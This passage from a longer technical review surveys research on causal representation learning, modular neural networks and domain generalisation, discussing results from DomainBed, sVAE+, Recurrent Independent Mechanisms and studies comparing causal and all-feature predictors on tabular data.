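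The model could do this if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success with the two familiar features but not with the new one, texture. The researchers had selected the examples for good results on the familiar features only, so the examples were not tuned to the test. Texture did not appear in the prompt's examples, but it was hardly new to the model, since ordinary text contains many descriptions of it. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of task that was missing from its training text.

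Explanations also helped the smaller agents when the data alone were ambiguous. In one experiment, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture together, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object stood out in each feature, and those that had to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

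### Choosing which tasks to learn from

One remedy is to train on more varied tasks, but this can make learning slower. If the mark's rate of agreement had varied evenly from 0% to 100% across the training hospitals, the network could recognise a random mark. But after three patients for whom the mark was right, it would estimate the rate at 80%, compared with 90% for the network trained on only two types of hospital. Another remedy is to generate training tasks that resemble the new one, as Deng and colleagues did for causal discovery.

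Mäkinen and colleagues instead give each new task its own starting point, based on the training tasks with the most similar causes. They describe every task by a short list of numbers z, a *causal embedding*, which summarises estimates of what causes the outcome. Standard Bayesian meta-learning expects every task's parameters to lie near a common centre θ. Their method expects them to lie near

θ + Wz

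where W is a table of weights learned from the training tasks. Suppose smoking has a large effect in half of the training diseases and none in the others. A shared starting point would assume a medium effect for any new disease. With an embedding that places the new disease among those affected by smoking, the learner can start from a large effect and needs fewer patients to confirm it.

The new task's embedding is unknown, so an expert answers a series of questions of the form "Is the new disease more like this one or that one?". Doctors can often answer from knowledge of how diseases arise, without seeing the data. The researchers prove that the causal starting point causes no more negative transfer than a shared one if the errors in the embedding are small compared with the new task's distance from the average training task, and some further conditions hold. The method is therefore most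 likely to help with unusual tasks, provided someone can say what they resemble.

In simulations, a learner with a shared starting point became less accurate as the new tasks differed more from the training tasks, while one with the correct causal embeddings stayed accurate. Embeddings based on correlations did best when the new tasks were similar to the training tasks and became unreliable when they were not. However, a competing method with no causal information also did well however different the tasks were, so the simulations do not show that causal embeddings were necessary.

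Results on medical records from the UK Biobank, a large health study, were mixed. The researchers trained models on some heart and lung diseases and used them to predict others. For heart attacks, they report the following chances that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it.

| Method | Score for heart attacks |
|---|---|
| No transfer from other diseases | 0.704 |
| MAML | 0.701 |
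| Causal embeddings, inferred from the expert's answers | 0.677 to 0.693 |
| Causal embeddings, taken from a larger reference dataset | 0.711 to 0.714 |

Learning from other diseases improved predictions for heart attacks only when the embeddings were better than those the method could infer from the expert's answers. For two lung diseases, the least like the training diseases, one type of causal embedding improved predictions even when the method inferred it from the answers. The expert in all these tests was a computer program that calculated its answers from the reference dataset and added some noise, so it is unknown how well doctors would do in its place.

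## Can networks learn causal variables and separate modules from raw data?

Most of the methods so far start from variables someone has already chosen, such as rain, umbrellas or the level of a protein. Cameras and gene sequencers don't supply such variables, so even a local change, like switching on the lamp in the earlier example, can look widespread in the data.

In *causal representation learning*, researchers try to recover the hidden variables behind raw data, usually together with the causal links between them. Researchers in a related area build networks from separate modules, hoping that each module will learn one mechanism.

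### Why the hidden variables are ambiguous

Suppose the world contains two hidden variables, A and B, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner sees only mixtures of them and proposes two variables of its own:

U = (A + B)/√2, V = (A − B)/√2

This rotates the pair (A, B) by 45 degrees and flips one sign. U and V are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A model built on U and V therefore fits the data exactly as well as one built on A and B, however much data there is. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle.

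The ambiguity partly disappears if the variables are not normally distributed. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) restates a classic theorem about independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. ICA can recover the hidden variables, up to their order and scale, if they are independent, at most one of them is normally distributed, and the data are a linear mixture of them. But hidden causes are often dependent, and a camera doesn't mix the positions of objects linearly. With a general nonlinear mixture, independence is not enough to recover the variables, whatever their distributions.

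### How sparse change removes the ambiguity

Suppose an experimenter can take two actions, one that raises A by 2 and one that raises B by 2. In terms of U and V, the first action raises both variables by 1.41, while the second raises U by 1.41 and lowers V by the same amount. The correct description, A and B, needs two arrows from actions to variables, while the rotated description, U and V, needs four. A learner that prefers fewer arrows will therefore choose A and B. The earlier experiment in which an encoder had to find an angle used the same idea, but measured how fast the learner adapted instead of counting arrows.

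*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. The learner observes a sequence of images or other data, and possibly the actions taken at each step. It has to find the hidden variables and a graph whose arrows show which earlier variables and actions influence each one. Under certain conditions, a model that fits the data perfectly with no more arrows than the true graph must have found the true variables, up to their order and a rescaling of each.

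One condition of the theorem is that an action affecting several variables must change them in different proportions on different occasions. No rotation of the variables can then make the action affect only one. If an action instead always raised A and B by the same amount, it would change U but not V. The learner would then prefer U and V, the wrong variables, because they need only one arrow from the action, while A and B need two.

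The graph must also distinguish each variable from the others. Suppose there are three hidden variables and three actions. The first action affects variables 1 and 2, the second affects 1 and 3, and the third affects 2 and 3. Variable 1 is the only one that the first two actions both affect, and the other two variables can be identified in the same way, even though no action affects just one variable. If all three actions affected only variables 1 and 2, those two could not be told apart.

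Links over time can serve the same purpose as actions. In the paper's main example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball. Each object's position depends on its own previous position. The robot can kick the ball and bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off the tree, but none of these influences runs both ways. These links satisfy the condition on the graph even without actions. Two billiard balls that can hit each other would not satisfy it unless actions distinguished them.

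Other assumptions are harder to meet. Different states of the world must produce different images, apart from some added noise, and hidden variables may influence each other only from one time step to the next. Daily records of rain and umbrellas would break the second assumption, because rain affects umbrellas on the same day. The theorem also covers only certain distributions, such as normally distributed variables whose averages respond to actions while their variances stay fixed.

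In practice, the learner can't search every graph. Lachapelle and colleagues give each possible arrow an adjustable probability and train a neural network to maximise

fit to the data − α × expected number of arrows

where α sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

They tested this on simulated data with 10 hidden variables and 20 observed ones. They scored each method by matching each learned variable with a true one and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. U and V would score only 0.71, even though a linear formula could recover A and B from them exactly. Most rival methods likewise captured the information but left the variables mixed. The new method clearly outperformed them with a suitable α, but only roughly matched them without the penalty. When the researchers broke one of the theorem's conditions, the penalty usually still helped, but less.

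### Fewer interventions and more realistic scenes

Many theorems of this kind require at least one intervention on every hidden variable, which is hard to meet when there are hundreds. Chen, Bello and colleagues need only two environments, but their method only identifies which hidden mechanisms differ between them, without recovering the variables themselves. An intervention may change any number of mechanisms, or even reverse arrows in the causal graph.

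Suppose the hidden variables follow

Z1 = noise₁, Z2 = 0.5 × Z1 + noise₂

and the observed data are linear mixtures of Z1 and Z2. Then noise₂ equals Z2 − 0.5 × Z1, which is some weighted sum of the observed data. ICA finds these weights separately in each environment. If the coefficient rises to 0.8, the weights for noise₂ change and those for noise₁ do not, so the second mechanism must be the one that shifted.

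This could let researchers count the changed mechanisms in real data instead of assuming there are few. But everything must be linear, and the noise terms must have distinct distributions that stay the same in every environment, with at most one of them normal.

Another problem is that an encoder cannot tell which object is which when several look the same. Swapping two identical balls, for example, leaves the image unchanged. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) examines a method that learns from pairs of images taken before and after a change to one property. With k identical balls, the average correlation between the variables the method learned and the true ones was at most 1/k.

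Their solution divides the image into objects and applies the same encoder to each one, so the encoder can learn about all the balls from a change to any one of them. With four balls, each described by a horizontal and a vertical position, the original method needs eight independent kinds of change, while the new one needs two. The new method separated the properties in tests on simple synthetic images.

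More recently, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, studied what a learner can do with a single example from outside its training range. They assume that an image depends on some hidden variables that determine its label and others that do not, and that only the second kind have taken unfamiliar values. If the change affects only a limited part of the image, as when a cow appears on the moon instead of in a field, the learner can in principle recognise the cow however strange the background is. If the change affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the theory guarantees success only for moderate changes and clearly distinct classes. They call the first kind of change sparse and the second dense, based on the number of affected pixels, so a change to one hidden variable can still be dense. They also used the theory to improve two existing methods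 that adapt to test images.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* unifies several of these results in one framework. It shows that finding causal directions and finding hidden variables often both depend on data whose distribution varies between environments. In one method it analyses, the learner needs two separate sources of variation, one in the noise that feeds each hidden variable and one in the causal links between the variables.

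Some causal representation learning methods have the more modest aim of learning features that predict a label, without recovering the hidden variables. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents one such method. Different causal structures call for different kinds of stability. If the label causes the inputs, for example, the features should be independent of the environment among cases with the same label. Enforcing the wrong kind of stability can discard useful information, so the method measures how badly the features violate each of three kinds and puts most weight on the one the features can best satisfy.

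### Genetic perturbations as sparse interventions

Biologists can perform many interventions. In one kind of experiment, they use the gene-editing system CRISPR to disable or alter a chosen gene in each of many cells, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in every cell. Genes tend to act together in larger processes, so a perturbation that directly affects one process can change the activity of hundreds of genes. The measurements are therefore not the causal variables.

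*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) adapts Lachapelle and colleagues' approach to such data. Its model, sVAE+, represents each cell by a short list of hidden processes, which a neural network converts into expected gene activity. The model assumes that each perturbation shifts the average of only a few processes. With 100 perturbations in the data, it starts by giving each one about a 1% chance of affecting any particular process, then revises these chances.

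In simulations with 15 hidden processes, a standard model without sparsity had an average correlation of 0.46 with the true processes. Lachapelle and colleagues' model, adjusted for this kind of data, reached 0.72, and sVAE+ did better. But only about half of the links that sVAE+ inferred between perturbations and processes were correct, and it found about half of the true links.

The tests on real data examine the main promise of localised change more directly. The researchers trained each model on cells with some perturbations, then gave it cells with new ones. The model relearned only how each new perturbation shifts the hidden processes, while the network that links those processes to genes stayed fixed. If that network has captured stable mechanisms, it should still work for the new perturbations.

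The first dataset had about 96,000 cells from a leukaemia cell line, each with one or two perturbed genes. The researchers held out the 30 perturbations with the largest effects. In the table, a lower score means the model assigned a higher probability to the measured gene activity.

| Model | Familiar perturbations | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ignores which perturbation a cell received | 717.0 | 776.3 |
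| Uses the perturbation, no sparsity | 715.7 | 777.9 |
| Lachapelle and colleagues' sparse model | 715.7 | 776.0 |
| sVAE+ | 716.3 | 775.3 |

The second row is the most informative. Giving the model the perturbation each cell received improved its fit to familiar perturbations but made it worse on new ones, and adding sparsity reversed the decline. The differences are small, though larger than the variation between training runs. sVAE+ improved on the standard model by about 0.1%. In a second, larger dataset, the researchers held out eight biological pathways in turn, and sVAE+ did best in most cases.

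In these tests, Lopez and colleagues compared only neural networks of the same family, with no simple baseline such as a linear model or the average effect of the known perturbations. The results therefore show that sparsity helps this kind of network, but not that the network itself is needed. They also did not test whether a model could predict the effect of a new perturbation without data from any cells that had received it.

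The fitted model also gives mixed evidence about localised change. Perturbations of related genes had similar effects on the hidden processes, which makes biological sense. But each perturbation affected several processes, even though the model initially favoured very few. Lopez and colleagues point out that experimenters often measure cells hours or days after the perturbation, by which time its effects may have spread through feedback between pathways. Earlier measurements might show sparser effects.

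### A test with known causes

Nobody knows the true hidden processes in a cell, so it is hard to check what such a model has found. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, therefore used a physical apparatus whose causes they controlled, a small tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. The brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters determine what the camera sees. The task is to recover these five settings from the images, with the help of other sensors in one test.

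The physics is simple. Up to the point where the camera is overexposed, pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the light settings. The filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the angle between them,

cos²(θ1 − θ2) + a small constant

and reflections around the edge of the image reveal each filter's own angle. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could reliably recover all five settings from images it had not seen, so the images do contain the necessary information.

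The researchers chose one method from each of three families and gave each method data that met its assumptions about the hidden variables. As a control, they ran the same tests on images and readings from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

| Method | Measure | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | correlation with true settings (1 is best) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive | errors in the causal graph (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
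| CITRIS | match with the correct setting (1 is best) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | largest match with a wrong setting (0 is best) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method learns by comparing environments. The researchers gave it 10,000 images from each of six environments. In each of five environments, they had shifted the mechanism of only one of the five settings. These changes were as localised as the hypothesis requires, but the method still failed on real images and produced very different graphs from run to run. Since it did well on the simulator, the researchers attribute the failure to noise in real images, because the method assumes there is none.

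CITRIS learns from sequences of images, with labels showing which setting an intervention changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data. The third method compares different views of the same scene, here camera images and sensor readings. It recovered the light settings but not the filter angles, even though one of the sensor readings was almost identical to the angle it had to recover. It performed about equally well on real and simulated data, so noise can't be the main reason for its failure.

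A negative result could also come from poor implementation. Gamella and colleagues guarded against this by first repeating the methods' original experiments, trying many training settings and consulting the inventors. For the last two methods, they still can't rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. They also did not use one of CITRIS's usual aids for choosing settings, because it requires the true answers. Three methods don't represent the whole field, especially since the researchers could test only those with usable code. But the negative result came from an apparatus far simpler than a street or a cell. Proofs that assume unlimited data and perfect training are evidently a poor guide to whether a method will work on real measurements.

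### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Some researchers build a modular structure into the network and test whether it copes better with change, rather than trying to prove that the network will find the true variables. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) did this in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. Their motivating example is a set of balls that move independently except when they collide. A standard recurrent network connects every part of its memory to every other part, so to represent six completely independent processes, it would have to learn to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero.

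Their network divides its memory among several modules, called RIMs, each with its own weights. At each step:

1. Each module compares its current state with the parts of the new input, and with an extra blank input that contains only zeros.
2. The modules that give the least attention to the blank input win the competition. The researchers fix the number of winners in advance, for example four out of six.
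3. Each winner reads the parts of the input that it attended to and updates its state using its own weights. The losers keep their states unchanged.
4. The winners may then read information from any of the other modules, including the losers.

Researchers hope that competition between modules will make each one specialise without being assigned a task. A change in one part of the world would then disrupt only the modules that deal with that part.

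In one test, the network had to store a short sequence of characters through a long blank period and then repeat it. After training with 50 blank steps, it still performed perfectly with 200, while a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) failed badly and a transformer made some errors. This clear improvement may have little to do with learning separate mechanisms. A module keeps its stored information when it doesn't update, so the design itself suits a task made up mostly of blank steps.

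A harder test used handwritten digits, which each network read one pixel at a time. The researchers trained the networks on small images and tested them on larger ones. The table gives the percentage of digits each network classified correctly.

| Network | 16 × 16 pixels | 19 × 19 pixels | 24 × 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
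| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The network did much better than its rivals on the larger images when four of its six modules were active, but with five active it did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19. Goyal and colleagues report that the best results on the memory task came with 30% to 70% of modules active, a range that includes four out of six but not five. A developer would have to choose how many modules to activate without seeing the new environment.

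Other tests changed the objects in a scene. After training on videos of four bouncing balls, the modular network predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's size barely narrowed the gap. The modular network also did better at finding a requested object among unfamiliar distractors, and in many Atari games. When the researchers removed the competition for input, the Atari results became substantially worse but were still better than the LSTM's, so competition accounts for only part of the benefit.

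All these tests measured performance without further training. They did not show whether the network could adapt to a local change by relearning only one module, which is the other advantage that localised change is supposed to offer.

### Do modules specialise on their own?

A modular network can perform well even if its modules don't correspond to anything in the world. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), using artificial tasks made of known rules. Each input contains some numbers and a label identifying the rule that applies. In the simplest tasks, every rule multiplies two numbers by its own pair of weights and adds the results. The ideal network would use one module for each rule.

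The researchers compared four designs: a single large network, an ordinary modular network that learns when to use each module, a modular network that makes this choice from the rule label alone, and a modular network in which the researchers assigned each rule to a module. The last design did best, and its advantage was large when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network did only slightly better than the single network. Its modules often failed to divide the work well. In one example, one module covered two rules while another was never active.

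So specialisation is useful, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce it, even when the network has as many modules as there are rules, unlimited data and a label that identifies the rule. Learners don't have any of these advantages with real data.

Limiting communication between modules can also encourage specialisation. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained two linked groups of 100 neurons. Each group received a different handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other group only whether that digit was odd or even.

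There were 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On two of the three measures, the groups began to specialise only when fewer than 100 of these connections existed. On the third, specialisation increased substantially only below about 1,100. With around 1,800 connections, the network's wiring still looked quite modular, but each group could be handling both digits.

Newer training methods have had more success. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method in which groups of neurons compete for inputs. On two standard photo datasets, the groups came to respond to particular classes of object without being assigned them, and accuracy barely fell. However, a group that responds to dogs may not have learned a mechanism that stays the same when the lighting or the camera changes.

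*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because its tasks combine several known functions. The modules learned the correct functions, up to scaling, if the modular part of the network was deep enough. If it was too shallow, the ordinary layers after it learned part of the functions instead.

The answer may also depend on where researchers look for modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that a network can have separate functions even if every neuron takes part in several of them. This is the rotation problem again. If one neuron carries A + B and another carries A − B, both respond to both variables, but the network still represents A and B separately, along directions that combine the two neurons. Tests of only single neurons or fixed groups of neurons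 could miss such modules. The paper's test is to disable a proposed module and measure whether this impairs one function but not the others.

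## Do causal and meta-learning methods beat ordinary training on real data?

Many of the tests described so far used simulated data or shifts that the researchers had created themselves. On real data, the obvious baseline is ordinary training on all the environments pooled together. By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for *domain generalisation*, which means training on several environments to predict well in an unseen one. But the studies used different networks, datasets and ways of tuning, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions.

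### The DomainBed tests

Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections. Two have artificial shifts: the coloured digits and a set of rotated digits. The other five contain pictures from different sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid each environment in turn, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For each method they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the weight of the penalty in invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

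Someone then has to choose among the 20 combinations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

1. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on spare examples from the training environments.
2. Leave out each training environment in turn, choose the settings that do best on the ones left out, and retrain on all of them.
3. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on examples from the hidden environment.

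A developer facing a new environment could not use the third rule, and the researchers do not regard it as a valid test. The rule roughly shows how well a method could do if someone happened to find good settings. The table shows average accuracy in the hidden environments for ordinary training, IRM and MLDG, the meta-learning method that trains on simulated shifts.

| Data | Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM | MLDG |
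|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven collections | Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| All seven collections | Leave one out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.2% |
| All seven collections | Hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Coloured digits only | Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Coloured digits only | Leave one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Coloured digits only | Hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 58.4% |

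Under every rule, none of the other eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

The coloured digits show why the rule matters. When colour usually points to the wrong label in the hidden environment, a network that follows colour gets 85% of the spare training examples right, while one that follows shape gets 75%. The first rule therefore selects the network that follows colour, which gets 10% right in the hidden environment. Some settings make IRM ignore colour, but a developer using this rule would reject them.

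The second rule imitates the arrival of a new environment, so it seems more suitable. But IRM and MLDG work by comparing environments, and when there are only two training environments, leaving one out means training on the other alone.

Even under the third rule, IRM's small lead came entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six collections, it averaged about 69%, compared with 71% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that any such rule depends on an assumption about how the new environment resembles the old ones.

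Ordinary training also did better in DomainBed than in earlier papers. In MLDG's original test, on pictures in four styles, it scored 70.0% and ordinary training scored 67.2%. On the same collection in DomainBed, MLDG scored 84.8% and ordinary training scored 85.7%. The DomainBed researchers credit a larger network, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, or training on randomly altered copies of the pictures. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, if the colours in the copies vary at random, the network learns not to rely on colour. A developer who already knows what will vary can therefore remove some unstable features without a special training objective.

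They add that their results do not refute the earlier papers, since a rival method might also improve with the same techniques. They also question some of the datasets, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons, for example, could collect and label a few.

### Later benchmarks

Ordinary training has remained hard to beat on image benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. They argue that a single predictor is best in every environment in these benchmarks, because the correct label for a dog is the same in a photograph or a sketch. They prove that giving a predictor information about its environment can reduce its error rate by no more than the share of cases in which the informed and uninformed predictors disagree, so the information doesn't help if they always agree.

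Results are more mixed for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods. They tried 11 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and chose among them using only the training environments. The table shows average accuracy for ordinary training and two of the eight methods, MOOSA and MBCD. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the new environment itself, as a rough ceiling.

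| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. The first conclusion is clearly right, since MBCD did well on actions but came last on motors. The second seems too harsh. In tests with more than one training environment, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons, with MOOSA ahead by 1 to 8 points.

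These gains are not evidence for causal methods, however. The study did not include IRM or MLDG, and MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. JAT is closer to searching for stable relations, since it is designed to remove information about the environment from the network's features. Its gains ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 points. All the methods became much less accurate when an input was corrupted or missing.

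### Causal features against all features

It is hard to tell whether a network has found causal features in images, but easier to check in tables of personal data because each column has a name. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to judge which inputs were causal.

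They labelled an input *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. A wider set, *arguably causal*, also includes inputs whose effect on the target is only plausible, and inputs that may both affect the target and be affected by it. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. An *anti-causal* input is an effect of the target.

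| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An employed adult earns at least $56,000 | A person has a diagnosis of diabetes |
| Environments | US regions | Racial groups |
| All inputs | 23 | 25 |
| Causal | 4 (age, sex, race, place of birth) | 4 (sex, education, past smoking, marital status) |
| Arguably causal, including the causal ones | 15 (for example, occupation) | 17 (for example, obesity) |
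| Anti-causal | 3 (for example, looking for work) | 6 (for example, high blood pressure) |

For every set of inputs, the researchers trained a wide range of models, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,000 for further checks.

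In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, to within the margin of error. Models restricted to arguably causal inputs came next, and those restricted to causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the causal-only models did little more than predict the most common answer.

In the income task, accuracy in the new region ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the inputs and the model. In the diabetes task, accuracy ranged only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, because most people do not have diabetes and a model that always predicts "no" is already right more than 80% of the time.

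Nastl and Hardt found that the lower accuracy of causal methods did not come with greater stability. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between environments when models used all inputs than when they used only causal ones. It fell less with causal inputs in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there the model simply predicted the most common outcome.

But the strict causal set is a weak test of the theory, because the guarantee for direct causes applies only if none are missing. A model that predicts income from age, sex, race and place of birth lacks education, occupation and hours worked, which surely affect income. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, because it should contain most of the recorded causes. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the fall in accuracy with this set was indistinguishable from the fall with all inputs. Removing the other inputs lowered accuracy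 somewhat without making the predictions detectably more stable.

### Why effects of the target helped

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

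An input that doesn't improve a model's accuracy on its own can still improve it when combined with another. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that each of two independent signs is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy. One sign raises the odds to 4 to 9, a 31% chance, so a model that sees only that sign still answers "healthy" for everyone. Both signs together raise the odds to 16 to 9, a 64% chance, so a model that sees both answers "sick" for people who have both.

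Nastl and Hardt also simulated shifts of various strengths. Using only the causal inputs worked better than using all inputs only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal inputs. This agrees with the earlier result that ordinary regression beats the causal slope when shifts are mild.

### IRM and causal discovery on the same data

Eight of the tasks had enough training environments for IRM and four other methods motivated by causality. None of the five improved on standard models that used the arguably causal inputs. Most of their scores fell between those of the causal and arguably causal input sets. The researchers suggest that these methods may have found features similar to the hand-picked ones, or may have had little predictive power. The first version of the study, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), reports that IRM's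 accuracy fell unusually little between regions in the income task, but this was rare among the eight tasks.

The researchers could run invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs with a stable relation to the target, on six tasks. In four, it rejected every subset of the inputs. The method should do this if a cause is missing or the target's own mechanism differs between environments, so the result is direct evidence that the theory's conditions did not hold in those tasks. It does not measure how far the tasks departed from those conditions. The test on the income task used data on more than 120,000 people, enough to detect very small differences.

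In a fifth task it found no causes. In the sixth, it identified two causes of unemployment, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt regard neither as a cause and consider the second an effect. The PC algorithm, which relies on independence tests, identified causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For diabetes it identified only high blood pressure, which the researchers classify as an effect of diabetes. No set of inputs chosen by these algorithms beat the arguably causal set.

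Some of the hand-made labels are probably wrong, so the researchers repeated the comparison after moving one input at a time, and also with 500 random subsets of inputs in each of 14 tasks. The only clear exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online course. Accuracy at new schools rose when the inputs no longer included the skill the question tested. That input is almost certainly causal, so these exceptions do not favour causal inputs either. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, and the training data may have contained too few examples of some of them.

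### Why more inputs might win

Nastl and Hardt suggest one explanation. If environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others, so a developer should just try to find that predictor. This holds if cases with the same inputs have the same mix of labels in every environment. In the scanner example, the two hospitals also differ only in how common each kind of case is, but similar images have a different mix of labels at each hospital, so the best predictor differs too.

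The WhyShift study found that the relation between inputs and labels often changes in tabular data, but this explanation can still hold because the best prediction may stay the same. Suppose 90% of people with a certain job and education earn above the threshold in one region and 60% do in another. "Above" is the best prediction in both regions. Accuracy for this group is 30 points lower in the second region, and no other predictor using the same inputs could do better there. Only another input that helps separate people above the threshold from those below it could improve accuracy, as English proficiency did for incomes in Puerto Rico.

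### The reply from causality researchers

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks did not meet the conditions under which causal inputs should perform better. They looked at three tasks where using all inputs had an especially large advantage: income, voting and public health insurance. Using Nastl and Hardt's measurements, they found that many inputs labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. Examples were race and place of birth in the income task, and age and poor eyesight in the insurance task. For many inputs outside the causal sets, the relation hardly changed.

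Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded causes affected the outcome. A third explanation is possible if inputs are examined one at a time. Suppose income depends on age and education in the same way everywhere, but one region has more graduates. People of a given age will earn more there on average, so the relation between age and income will differ even though the mechanism is the same and both causes are in the data.

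Their synthetic example shows what would have to be different for causal inputs to win. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for a list of other inputs and a and b are fixed. In training, s = 1. If s is still 1 in the new environment, the model that uses everything does better. If s is −1, so that the relation between r and y reverses, the model that uses only x does better.

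The mean squared errors below are for a single input r, with a = b = 1 and a variance of 1 for x, r and the noise.

| Inputs used | s = 1 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 2 | 2 |
| x and r | 1 | 5 |

In this version, x alone is the better choice once s falls below 0.5, so the relation does not have to reverse completely. The example is awkward because r appears in the equation that produces y. By the usual definition, this makes r a cause whose influence has changed, whereas the scanner mark was an effect of the disease. The ranking can reverse in either case.

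The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory", and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tabular data of this kind. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who recommend causal methods. Machlanski and colleagues reply that the study should have checked whether inputs were stable before treating them as causal. That check is reasonable when testing the theory, but it offers limited help to someone building a predictor, who can check stability only across the training environments they have, and not at all if they have just one. It is also unclear what the causal labels add if stability is what matters, since many of the stable inputs were not causes.

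### Do benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

On many popular benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environments are also the most accurate in the new one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark with this pattern cannot measure the benefit of ignoring unstable features, and that most leading benchmarks have it.

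In the scanner example, suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases at the training hospital but only 80% at a new one. Although the mark is unstable, a model that follows it is still more accurate at the new hospital than one that uses the medical sign (80% versus 75%), so a method that successfully ignored the mark would appear to have failed. Ignoring the mark improves accuracy only if its agreement with the diagnosis falls below 75%.

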